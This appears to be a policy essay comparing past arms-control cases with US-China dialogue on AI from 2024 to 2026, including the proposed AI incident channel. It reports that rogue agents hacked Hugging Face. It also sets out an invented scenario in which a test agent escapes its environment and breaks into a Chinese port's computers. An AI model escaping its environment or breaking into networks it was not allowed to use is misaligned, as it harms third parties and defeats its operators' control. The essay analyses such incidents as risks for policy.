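Capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, were the strategic arms of the early twentieth century. In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were building or planning expensive new ones. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* describes how Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference on 12 November by naming the ships that should be scrapped or left unfinished. His plan, which he had kept secret, stunned the other delegations. Less than three months later, on 6 February 1922, five countries signed a treaty.

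The text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) gave each navy a fixed total:

| | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) | Capital ships as a share of the American limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 100% |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | 33% |
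| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | 33% |

The treaty limited new capital ships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns and, with a few exceptions, barred the parties from starting any for ten years. It provided for no inspectors, but each government had to tell the others when it authorised, began and completed a replacement ship, and how large the ship was. A government could lie about a ship's tonnage, but it could hardly hide a battleship that took years to build.

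The three main rivals had not made smaller naval agreements first, and the Americans did not make the offer out of trust. President Warren Harding had wanted to finish the American building programme, but Congress pushed him into naval talks by voting overwhelmingly for a resolution, proposed by Senator William Borah, that called for them. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, who discussed the plan with Harding, did not believe that Britain or Japan would accept it. Harding told a friendly journalist that if they refused, the United States would race.

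Neither Britain nor Japan could afford that. The National Interest reports that the British economy shrank by 9.7 percent in 1921. The prime minister, David Lloyd George, was attached to British naval supremacy but feared competing with "the greatest resources in the world". Japan's naval budget had grown from about 85 million yen in 1915 to 484 million in 1921, almost a third of all government spending. Its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, had championed the build-up but said the country could not continue at that pace.

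The treaty is good evidence that cost matters, and cost helps to explain why Japan settled for three fifths of the American tonnage. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Katō recognised that mutual limits would also shrink the American fleet and make it less of a threat. Without a treaty, Japan would probably have fallen further behind. The Soviet Union was also behind in 1964, but its leaders evidently thought they could catch up, and they were right. Whether the weaker side expects to catch up may therefore matter more than how far behind it is when the talks begin.

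A gradualist can fairly object that these countries hardly needed to build trust. They had just won a war on the same side, Britain and Japan had been allies since 1902, and Britain and the United States had limited their warships on the Great Lakes since 1817. This makes the 1922 treaty weak evidence of what enemies can do. The common-cause view could also account for the treaty. The 1914-1918-online article *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021) explains that the conference was meant to create a new order in the Asia-Pacific and that it produced a separate treaty on China.

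The Washington treaty's limits lasted about fourteen years. The 1930 London naval treaty (text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*) extended the pause in building capital ships to the end of 1936. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which ended two years later. In the meantime the navies competed in cruisers, because the negotiators of 1922 had capped the size of each cruiser but not the number. SALT I left a similar gap for MIRVs.

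### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have made several small agreements but have never agreed to limit their missiles or warheads. The officers who direct each side's military operations have had a hotline since 1971. In December 1988 the two governments agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992. In 2005 they agreed to give at least three days' notice of ballistic missile tests.

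The agreements have been useful and durable. The exchange of lists survived the Kargil war of 1999, and in May 2025 the two military operations chiefs used their hotline to arrange a ceasefire after four days of fighting. But the two countries have not extended the agreements to more sensitive matters. Even the rule on missile tests leaves out cruise missiles. India accidentally fired one into Pakistan in March 2022 and acknowledged it publicly only two days later.

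India and Pakistan are an awkward case for the parity-and-cost view as well, because their arsenals are roughly equal, at under 200 warheads each. One reason they have no limits is that India also needs its weapons to deter China, which has a much larger arsenal. A ceiling agreed with Pakistan alone would limit India's arsenal but not China's. Another reason is that India's conventional forces are far stronger than Pakistan's. After both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998, Pakistan proposed a restraint agreement that would have covered conventional forces too, and India declined. The two governments also share no political worry comparable to West Germany's nuclear status, and they still disagree about Kashmir.

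### The United States and China

The United States and China agreed on a direct link between their leaders in 1998 and one between their defence ministries in 2008. In 2014 they added two voluntary agreements, one on notifying each other of major military activities and one on safe behaviour when their ships and aircraft meet.

Chinese leaders and officials have several times declined to talk when it mattered:

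- May 1999: American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and President Jiang Zemin did not take President Clinton's call for several days.
- April 2001: an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, and American diplomats spent hours trying to reach anyone in authority.
- February 2023: the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, and the Chinese defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

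In 2023 the Chinese defence ministry explained that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation; the equipment was not at fault. Beijing tends to withhold contact to show displeasure, whereas Kosygin used the Hotline in 1967 even to make a threat. The two governments likewise met in November 2023 to discuss nuclear arms control, but China chose not to follow up because of American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The new channel for AI incidents could face the same problem.

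The parity-and-cost view explains the lack of limits at least as well as these broken contacts do. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that China has about 600 warheads and is producing more. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts the American and Russian stockpiles at more than 5,000 each and concludes that China has less reason to accept limits. China has traditionally insisted that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. According to President Trump, the Chinese say they will stop building if the United States gives up 2,000 weapons. Soviet diplomats took a similar position in 1964, when they rejected a freeze and proposed deep American cuts instead.

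A fixed ratio like the one agreed in 1922 looks unpromising here. A ratio based on existing stockpiles would limit China to about an eighth of what either rival has, and unlike Japan in 1921, China shows little sign of being unable to afford more.

### The lapse of New START

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START), signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arms. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It is a hard test of the idea that trained staff and procedures sustain agreements, because no earlier rivals had so many of either. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a digest published for the American Society of International Law, lists 328 on-site inspections, 25,449 notifications and 19 meetings of the treaty's commission by February 2023.

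By then much of this had stopped. The two governments suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When Washington tried to resume them in August 2022, six months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Moscow exempted all its facilities, complaining that sanctions kept its own inspectors from travelling. That November it called off a meeting of the commission four days before it was due to start, and in February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation. Washington responded by withholding its own data and notifications. The U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) could not certify that Russia was complying.

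The limits lasted longer than the procedures. Moscow promised in 2023 to respect the numbers until the treaty expired, and each side could still partly check the other's compliance. The Deep Cuts Commission's *The Uncertain Future of New START* (2023) judged that each side could count missiles, launchers and bombers with fairly high confidence using satellites and other national technical means, though confidence about warheads would decline without inspections. A smaller agreement from 1988 also looked likely to survive. An American official quoted in Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 27 No. 09* expected Russia to keep giving notice of missile tests under it.

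New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered the previous September to keep to its central limits for another year. Trump called this a "good idea", but Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Washington never formally replied. Since then:

- On the day of expiry, Axios' *U.S. and Russia agree to observe New START nuclear pact after expiration* (2026) reported an informal understanding to observe the terms for at least six months. The Kremlin's spokesman replied that any extension could only be formal, according to PBS's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*.
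- On 11 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would stay within the limits only as long as the United States did.
- In late September the Kremlin said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday", as DeCamp reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).
- In October officials from the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT met in New York. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) notes that none of them has publicly described the results.
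- On 19 November Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no limits and, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), no timetable.

The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) criticizes the continued lack of negotiations with either Russia or China as of December. Xi's statement at Shenzhen may offer an opening, because it left out the usual demand for American and Russian cuts first.

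New START's lapse does not refute the gradualists' account of how limits begin. They could also say that inspections and notifications helped the treaty work for a decade. But experienced staff could not save it once their governments had fallen out over Ukraine. Equality in the weapons the treaty counted was not enough to preserve it either. Washington wanted something different, and American officials objected that the treaty left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, where Russia is ahead, and did nothing about China.

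### Comparing the cases

| | Early agreements | Parity | Cost pressure | Means of checking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union, 1963–72 | Hotline, Partial Test Ban, Outer Space Treaty, NPT | Rough, by 1969 | Strong on missile defences | Satellites | SALT I |
| Naval powers, 1921–22 | No series of naval agreements | US and Britain equal; Japan at 60% | Severe in Britain and Japan | Ships hard to hide; exchange of data | Limits until 1936 |
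| India and Pakistan | Hotline, 1988 and 2005 agreements | Rough, in warheads | Not enough to bring limits | No agreed inspections of arsenals | No limits |
| United States and China | Leader and defence links, 2014 agreements | None | Little sign of it in China | Satellites, mainly for launchers | No limits |
| United States and Russia, 2020–26 | Decades of treaties and inspections | In strategic arms | Not enough to save the treaty | Satellites; inspections until 2020 | Limits lapsed |

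The naval treaty shows that rivals can agree to arms limits without making smaller agreements first, and India and Pakistan have had small agreements for decades without reaching limits. The same cases suggest that parity is neither necessary nor sufficient, since the naval powers agreed to limits without it and India and Pakistan have not agreed to limits despite having it.

The cases in the table also seem to differ in whether the parties had a strong rival outside the bargain. The five countries at Washington included all the leading naval powers, and China's arsenal was still small when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limits in 1972. In the three cases without lasting limits, at least one government has had to worry about an outside nuclear rival. This may matter, but with only five cases it may also be a coincidence.

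These cases also do not measure how much small agreements help. Suppose small agreements raise the chance of limits from 10 to 30 percent, and 50 of 100 rivalries have such agreements. We would then expect 15 of those 50 to reach limits and 35 not to, while 5 of the other 50 would reach limits without early agreements. Forty rivalries would look like counterexamples, even though small agreements tripled the chance of limits. A proper estimate would need a list of rivalries chosen without regard to how they ended, including those in which nobody proposed a hotline or a treaty. Even that estimate could not rule out that small agreements were indispensable in the particular circumstances of 1972.

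## What the three views advise for agreements on AI

Like Washington and Moscow in 1963, the United States and China have begun with agreements that leave both sides free to build what they like. Since 2024 they have held talks on AI, made statements about human control and agreed to warn each other of serious incidents. The three explanations of SALT lead to different advice about what they should do next.

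### The steps so far, 2024–2026

- 14 May 2024: officials meet in Geneva. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials.
- 16 November 2024: in Lima, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirm that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.
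- May 2026: at a summit in Beijing, President Donald Trump and Xi agree that their governments will hold a dialogue on AI, according to Zhu (2026), in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*.
- 20 September 2026: in New York, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposes an alert system for AI incidents to the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, notes that the two sides kept export controls on computer chips out of the talks.
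- 26 September 2026: after a summit in Washington, both governments announce a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next round due by the end of November.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi discuss AI again in Shenzhen.

The two governments do not yet use the same name for the technology. The White House announced that both sides would call it "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese announcement, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), calls it artificial intelligence.

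It is unclear whether the November round took place as a separate meeting of officials. Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on pre-release testing of advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The presidents talked about AI in Shenzhen, but five days later Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as due in November.

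Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed in their conversation that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition" of minimum (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination against the security risks of AI and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not quote the terms that Bessent and Trump described.

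A gradualist can see some growth between the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, and the one Bessent described, which covers every major military operation and came under a different American president. But neither side can check whether the other keeps a human in charge, and both may be giving up very little, since few generals want a machine to start a war for them. Washington likewise gave up little in the UN resolution on weapons in orbit, because it had no plans to put them there.

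The organisations running the talks have changed more than the wording. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side of the earlier talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In 2026 the Treasury took over, and the two countries began discussing AI in the same talks as tariffs. China's commerce ministry described the September session as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. The new dialogue therefore seems to have inherited little staff or procedure from the Geneva talks, much as SALT inherited little from the Committee of Principals.

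### The case for small steps

The September summit also produced a promise to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries. Supporters of these steps make different arguments for them. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that regular contact between officials could make the present stability "more durable and institutionalized" than friendship between two presidents can (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Kennedy's death and Khrushchev's fall are good reasons to take this argument seriously, because they show how suddenly a relationship between leaders can end.

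Others see the channel as the first item in a natural sequence. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, calls it a good first step, but points out that an alert is useful only after something has gone wrong. He thinks the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent's speech put a mild version of this on the agenda two weeks earlier, but exchanging good practice on tests is much weaker than requiring anyone to pass them. Abiri adds that an American idea, now official policy, stands in the way. Trump offered little encouragement in Shenzhen, where he said he opposed "strong regulations that seek to control and suppress SI".

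Scholars at Fudan University (2026) credit the May summit with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks and consider the long-term prospects promising. Brookings also keeps its ambitions modest. It writes of "understandings" that might come out of the dialogue, and lists the questions that the two governments have to settle first:

- who should attend;
- how to treat open-source models, which anyone can download and alter;
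- whether China should have access to American models;
- how the talks relate to the controls on chip exports;
- when to bring in other countries.

The question about chips is the hardest to postpone. Stanciuc's report shows that the negotiators managed to postpone it in September. Khrushchev did the same with underground tests, and Nye's negotiators would recognise the skill of setting aside a subject that would sink the talks. But a limit on AI development would almost certainly have to deal with chips, so the two governments have so far practised only on the easier subjects.

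Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that bureaucracy is a harder problem for the dialogue than trust and strategy, which usually get more attention. It says that leaders' endorsement of talks produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can test models, set thresholds and follow up. The American record of the 1960s supports this. When strategic talks finally became possible, Washington was helped most by its draft positions and the people who had argued over them.

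Bessent's argument is different because it starts from American strength, and it implies that Washington can safely talk because it is ahead. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) quotes him describing the talks as a way to get more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world". After Shenzhen he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead, and that competition would not affect the agreement on military decisions.

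That is true of talking, but the United States was also ahead when Johnson proposed his freeze, and its lead gave Moscow a reason to refuse. China could accept the incident channel because a warning system does not lock either country into its position in the race. Bessent's argument explains why these steps were possible, but it gives no reason to expect Beijing to accept a limit that preserves the American lead.

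### Sign what is easy, if the other side can check it

A gradualist would advise both governments to sign whatever they can agree on now and use each agreement to prepare for a harder one. They might start by testing the incident channel every month, then exchange methods for testing models, then notify each other before training unusually large ones. They would agree on rules about what a developer may release only after that.

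Under Osgood's theory, a government can also act before the two sides have agreed on a text. Washington could announce that it will publish a technical account of every serious incident involving an American model, do so on schedule, and invite Beijing to respond however it chose. The accounts would give away little if they left out how to repeat an attack. If Beijing began to publish accounts too, each side would learn something about how candid the other was, at little risk.

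The experience of the 1960s suggests that the other side must be able to check a step. The production cuts of 1964 were not inspected, and they only left American officials asking for more proof. The promise to keep humans in charge of military decisions has the same weakness. A monthly test of the incident channel is much less impressive, but each side would know at once whether the other had answered.

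The subject of the small agreements also matters. Soviet diplomats learned nothing about missiles from practice with a telegraph link, and Wheeler objected to GRIT on the grounds that good conduct over small things need not carry over to large ones. So the small agreements most likely to help are those that require officials to work on what a later limit would cover, such as how to measure what a model can do. A series of cordial declarations could easily leave out that work.

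### Draft the limit before it is possible

On the parity-and-cost view, none of this will produce limits until both governments doubt that they can win. Washington does not sound doubtful at present. Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that China's chipmakers were "probably many years behind". Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. If Washington proposed to freeze both countries' computing power at current levels, Beijing would have the same reason to refuse that Moscow had in 1964.

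On this view, governments should spend less effort on goodwill and more on preparation. A modern equivalent of ACDA's unused draft of late 1964 would be a set of draft treaties written for different balances of power, with a verification method that each government's own intelligence agencies had tested. Officials would revise the drafts every year. They would also need to agree among themselves on what they were prepared to give up, which the Committee of Principals found hard.

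Preparation of this kind can also help governments act quickly after a crisis. The Cuban missile crisis gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a motive for a test ban, and they could act within a year partly because negotiators had been working on one since the 1950s. A frightening accident with AI might create a similar motive, but without earlier work it could fade before anyone had written a workable text.

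However, the view has two problems when applied to AI. The first is that a treaty would save neither government much money. A missile in a silo earns nothing, so a government saves money by not building it. But AI systems earn money for the companies that build them, and private investors pay for most of the work in the United States. A treaty would more likely reduce both countries' tax revenue and growth, so half of the explanation that worked for ABMs does not apply to AI.

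The second problem is that parity in AI may not calm the rivalry. Once each superpower could destroy the other, a few hundred more missiles gave it little advantage. But if leaders believe that better AI will help their scientists build still better AI, they might expect even a small lead to grow, and two rivals who are almost level would then have more reason to hurry than one who is hopelessly behind. Such a race would end in limits only if both sides stopped believing that winning would bring a large advantage, or came to fear the AI they were trying to build.

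Officials will also find it hard to agree on when parity has arrived. Kissinger and Schlesinger could not settle whether to compare launchers or payload. For AI, officials could compare the number of chips, the quality of the best models, or how widely the army and industry use those models, and each measure may show a different gap.

### Start with a fear that both governments share

The common-cause view suggests looking at what both governments fear. In September, Bessent named two such fears, agents that escape control and non-state actors, especially those who carry out cyberattacks (Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*). Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as running programs or using other people's websites. The experts interviewed in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) also see room for cooperation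 on shared vulnerabilities such as cybersecurity, despite deep mistrust and American accusations of theft.

Misuse of AI by third parties resembles the problem that led to the NPT. In both cases the two leading powers would gain if fewer others had a dangerous technology, and they can agree on that without trusting each other. They might begin by trading warnings about criminal groups and setting common standards for protecting powerful models from theft. Later they might ask their own companies not to publish models above a certain level of danger.

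The NPT also required Washington to give up the Multilateral Force, which it had promoted to its ally West Germany for years. A similar bargain on AI would require each government to restrain its own companies. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek are known for releasing models that anyone can download. Bessent has already complained of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use, so what he calls a shared fear is partly a complaint about China. Moscow and Washington had less of this difficulty over West Germany, if any, because neither was giving it nuclear weapons of its own.

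A shared interest can also lead two governments away from limits. On 24 September Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also" (Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026)). Xi's public remarks do not support this, and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) contrasts the two men's positions at Shenzhen. But if Trump was even partly right, the shared interest would produce agreements that restrict other people but not either country's leading developers. Myrdal criticized the superpowers' partial measures for the same reason.

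Loss of control is a more promising fear to start from, because a government that worries about its own agents breaking loose has a reason to restrain its developers whether it is ahead or behind. Bessent's comments suggest that Washington is far from drawing that conclusion. After rogue agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools, he blamed OpenAI's management, not the agents, and said the laboratories could slow down whenever they chose. He was treating the incident as a matter of corporate liability, which requires no agreement with China.

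### What the incident channel would have to leave behind

The incident channel can be used to test all this advice. Neither government has published much about it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that the public statements do not specify who will staff it or what happens after an alert, and Berkowitz found no indication of which incidents would qualify.

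Suppose that an American company is testing an agent that gets out of its test environment and breaks into the computers of a Chinese port. The names and details are invented, but the sequence would be much the same in any serious case:

1. The company notices and decides whether to tell the American government. Unless a law or contract requires it to report, it may wait until its lawyers have finished.
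2. An American official decides whether the incident is serious enough for an alert.
3. Someone in Beijing receives the message, understands it, and knows who can disconnect the port.
4. Chinese officials decide whether to believe it. They have to consider that Washington may have attacked the port on purpose and is now calling it an accident.
5. When the port is working again, the two sides try to establish what happened and whether they should have known sooner.

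The fourth step differs most from 1967. When Johnson told Kosygin that American aircraft were not taking part in the war, Moscow could check this with its own ships. In the AI case, Chinese investigators could study the port's computers, but only the company would have the records of what its agent was doing and why. The company might refuse to hand them over because they could also reveal how the model works, and an alert without evidence might increase suspicion.

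A bare message line would leave nothing behind for later negotiators. The table lists what a better one could leave.

| What the channel needs | Use during an incident | Use in a later limit |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent technical staff on both sides | They understand the message and know whom to call | Negotiators who have worked on real cases with their counterparts |
| A written alert threshold | Officials do not have to argue about what counts as serious | A first definition of dangerous behaviour, which a treaty could adapt |
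| Shared testing methods | Each side can judge whether its own models could do the same | A way to decide which models the limit covers |
| A joint record of past cases | Investigators can recognise a repeated fault | Evidence of which rules would have prevented harm |
| A duty on companies to report | Governments hear of incidents in time | Experience of enforcing rules on developers at home |

The threshold is probably the most useful of these. Two governments might agree to send an alert whenever a model, without human instruction, breaks into a network that its operators do not own. A later agreement could reuse that wording to forbid companies from releasing a model that does this in tests until they have corrected it. Its drafters would not have to begin by arguing about what the danger was, though they would still have to agree on the prohibition. The shared wording would not be evidence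 that the channel had made the later agreement possible.

Shared testing methods conflict with Coe and Vaynman's security requirement, which is that the other side must not learn too much from monitoring. A test of whether a model can attack a power station contains, in effect, instructions for attacking one. The two sides could exchange the general method and scoring rules but keep the tasks secret, and each would test its own models. Neither side could be sure the other was reporting its scores honestly, so this arrangement would be enough for exchanging experience but too weak for a treaty.

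The closest model in the SALT record is the Standing Consultative Commission, which met whether or not there was a crisis. Regular meetings would matter even more with China, which has tended not to answer military hotlines when it is displeased. According to Geopolitechs, Beijing seemed to treat the earlier AI talks as one pillar of the wider relationship, rather like the old climate dialogues, while Washington treated them as specialised risk management. A channel that one side regards as a sign of good relations is likely to go unused when relations worsen, which is when an alert would matter most.

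Its place in the trade talks adds to this danger. The trade truce was due to expire in January 2027, and the two presidents have yet to complete the tariff cuts. If they quarrel over soybeans, the same officials will be responsible for handling both that dispute and AI alerts.

### Could a cheap agreement get in the way of a costly one?

Critics worry that small steps let leaders claim a success and move on. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs feared that the test ban would create euphoria, and once it had moved tests underground, the public had less fallout to protest. Leaders face the same temptation with AI. Bessent listed the understanding on military decisions among the major achievements of Trump's trip, although no one has yet had to change anything because of it.

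The usual reply is that no more demanding agreement is available for the small one to displace. Trump opposed guardrails two days before his government announced the channel, so he was hardly close to accepting a limit that the channel could replace. This reply is convincing for 2026, but it would be less convincing after a serious accident, when voters might demand strong action and governments might only hold a meeting through the channel.

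Whether the danger outweighs the benefit depends on how much the small agreement leaves behind. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that without the channel the two governments have a 40 percent chance of negotiating seriously about limits in the next ten years, and that such a negotiation has a 25 percent chance of succeeding. The overall chance of a limit is then 10 percent. Now suppose the channel reduces the pressure to negotiate, and the chance of serious negotiation falls to 30 percent.

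| Chance that serious talks succeed | Overall chance of a limit |
|---|---|
| 25 percent, because the channel taught nobody anything | 7.5 percent |
| 33 percent | 10 percent, the same as without the channel |
| 50 percent, because it left trained staff, thresholds and tests | 15 percent |

The critics are right about the first row and the gradualists are right about the last. In this example, the channel has to raise the success rate of later talks by a third just to offset the complacency it causes. A channel with no staff or threshold is unlikely to do that, but it might still be worth having for its own sake, since preventing one misunderstanding between nuclear powers would justify a great deal of diplomatic effort.

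### Where the analogy breaks

The American and Soviet governments owned their missiles, so when Nixon and Brezhnev agreed to stop building silos, they could order their own armed forces to comply. In the United States, and to a large extent in China, companies develop the leading AI systems, and they usually know what a new model can do before their governments do. A limit would therefore require two kinds of agreement, one between the governments and one between each government and its own developers. The second may be harder to reach in the United States, where Trump has said the Justice Department is the only guardrail the country needs. The Chinese government has more power over its companies, but American officials would have to take its word that it had used that power.

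Verification is an even greater problem. SALT I could rely on satellites because missile silos are large, slow to build and fixed in place. An AI model, by contrast, is a file that someone can copy in minutes, and a satellite photograph of a data centre cannot show whether its machines are being used to train a weapon or recommend films.

Chips are the nearest equivalent to launchers, because they are physical objects that only a few companies can make. Negotiators might limit how many advanced chips each country uses for AI, as their predecessors limited launchers instead of warheads. One difficulty is that companies can rent computing power across borders, so the location of a chip does not show who is using it, which is why the American restrictions announced in November had to cover overseas data centres. Another is that better software lets developers do more with the same chips, just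 as MIRVs let each side put more warheads on the missiles SALT I allowed. A treaty that limited only chips might look as incomplete after five years as the Interim Agreement did.

Inspectors could see more by examining a data centre's records or fitting its chips with monitoring devices. But they would have to learn what the machines were doing without learning how the best models work, which is the secret each side most wants to keep. Satellites currently reveal little about AI, and inspectors would learn a great deal. These are the two cases in which Coe and Vaynman's model predicts no agreement. Research into monitoring that reveals less would help whichever view is right, and on the parity-and-cost view it is the most valuable thing anyone can do now.

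AI models also change faster than missiles did. Nearly nine years passed between the Hotline memorandum and SALT I, but an ICBM might stay in service for decades. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so ordinary models may exceed a treaty's definition of a dangerous one by the time diplomats agree on it. Negotiators could instead limit things that change more slowly, such as data centres and their power supply. They could also write the treaty in general terms and let a joint commission revise the thresholds, although either side could block a revision if the commission worked by consensus.

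If AI becomes dangerous in three or four years, two governments that complete one small agreement at a time will also be too late in reaching the large one that limits AI. They would have to draft that limit while still setting up the channel between them, which combines the gradualists' advice with that of their critics.

### Evidence to look for by the end of 2028

Another two years will not settle the argument, but some events would fit one view much better than the others.

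| Observation | View it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Officials from the incident channel help to draft a later agreement and reuse its thresholds or tests | Gradualist | The small agreement has left people and methods that negotiators use |
| Both sides keep answering alerts during a serious dispute over Taiwan, tariffs or chips | Gradualist | The habit of talking has outlasted the political mood that produced it |
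| Beijing accepts warnings and exchanges but refuses any cap on computing power while it is behind in chips | Parity-and-cost | Moscow did the same with missiles in 1964 |
| Talks on a cap begin soon after American officials admit that they cannot keep their lead, even though the channel has done little | Parity-and-cost | The balance has changed and the small agreements have not mattered |
| The two governments act together against criminals or downloadable models and leave their own leading developers alone | Common-cause | They cooperate exactly where their fears overlap |
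| An accident frightens both governments, and they restrict their own developers within months | Common-cause | A shared fear has produced a limit without parity or a long series of steps |

A limit reached while the United States was still clearly ahead would be the strongest evidence against the parity-and-cost view. The gradualist view would be hurt most if Beijing abandoned a channel in the first serious quarrel even though the channel had staff, thresholds and regular meetings. The failure of a channel without those things would count for much less, because a gradualist could fairly say that nobody had tried the method.

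The absence of any limit by the end of 2028 would be weak evidence against all three views, because there was no sign of SALT at the end of 1965 either, more than two years after the test ban. A channel followed by a limit would not be enough to prove the gradualists right, just as the sequence of 1963–1972 is not. To judge this sooner than historians could judge SALT, outsiders would need to know who drafted the limit, what earlier texts the drafters used, and when each government decided it wanted a limit.

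Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If they name the offices that will run the channel or publish a threshold for using it, they will go further than the September and November statements did.
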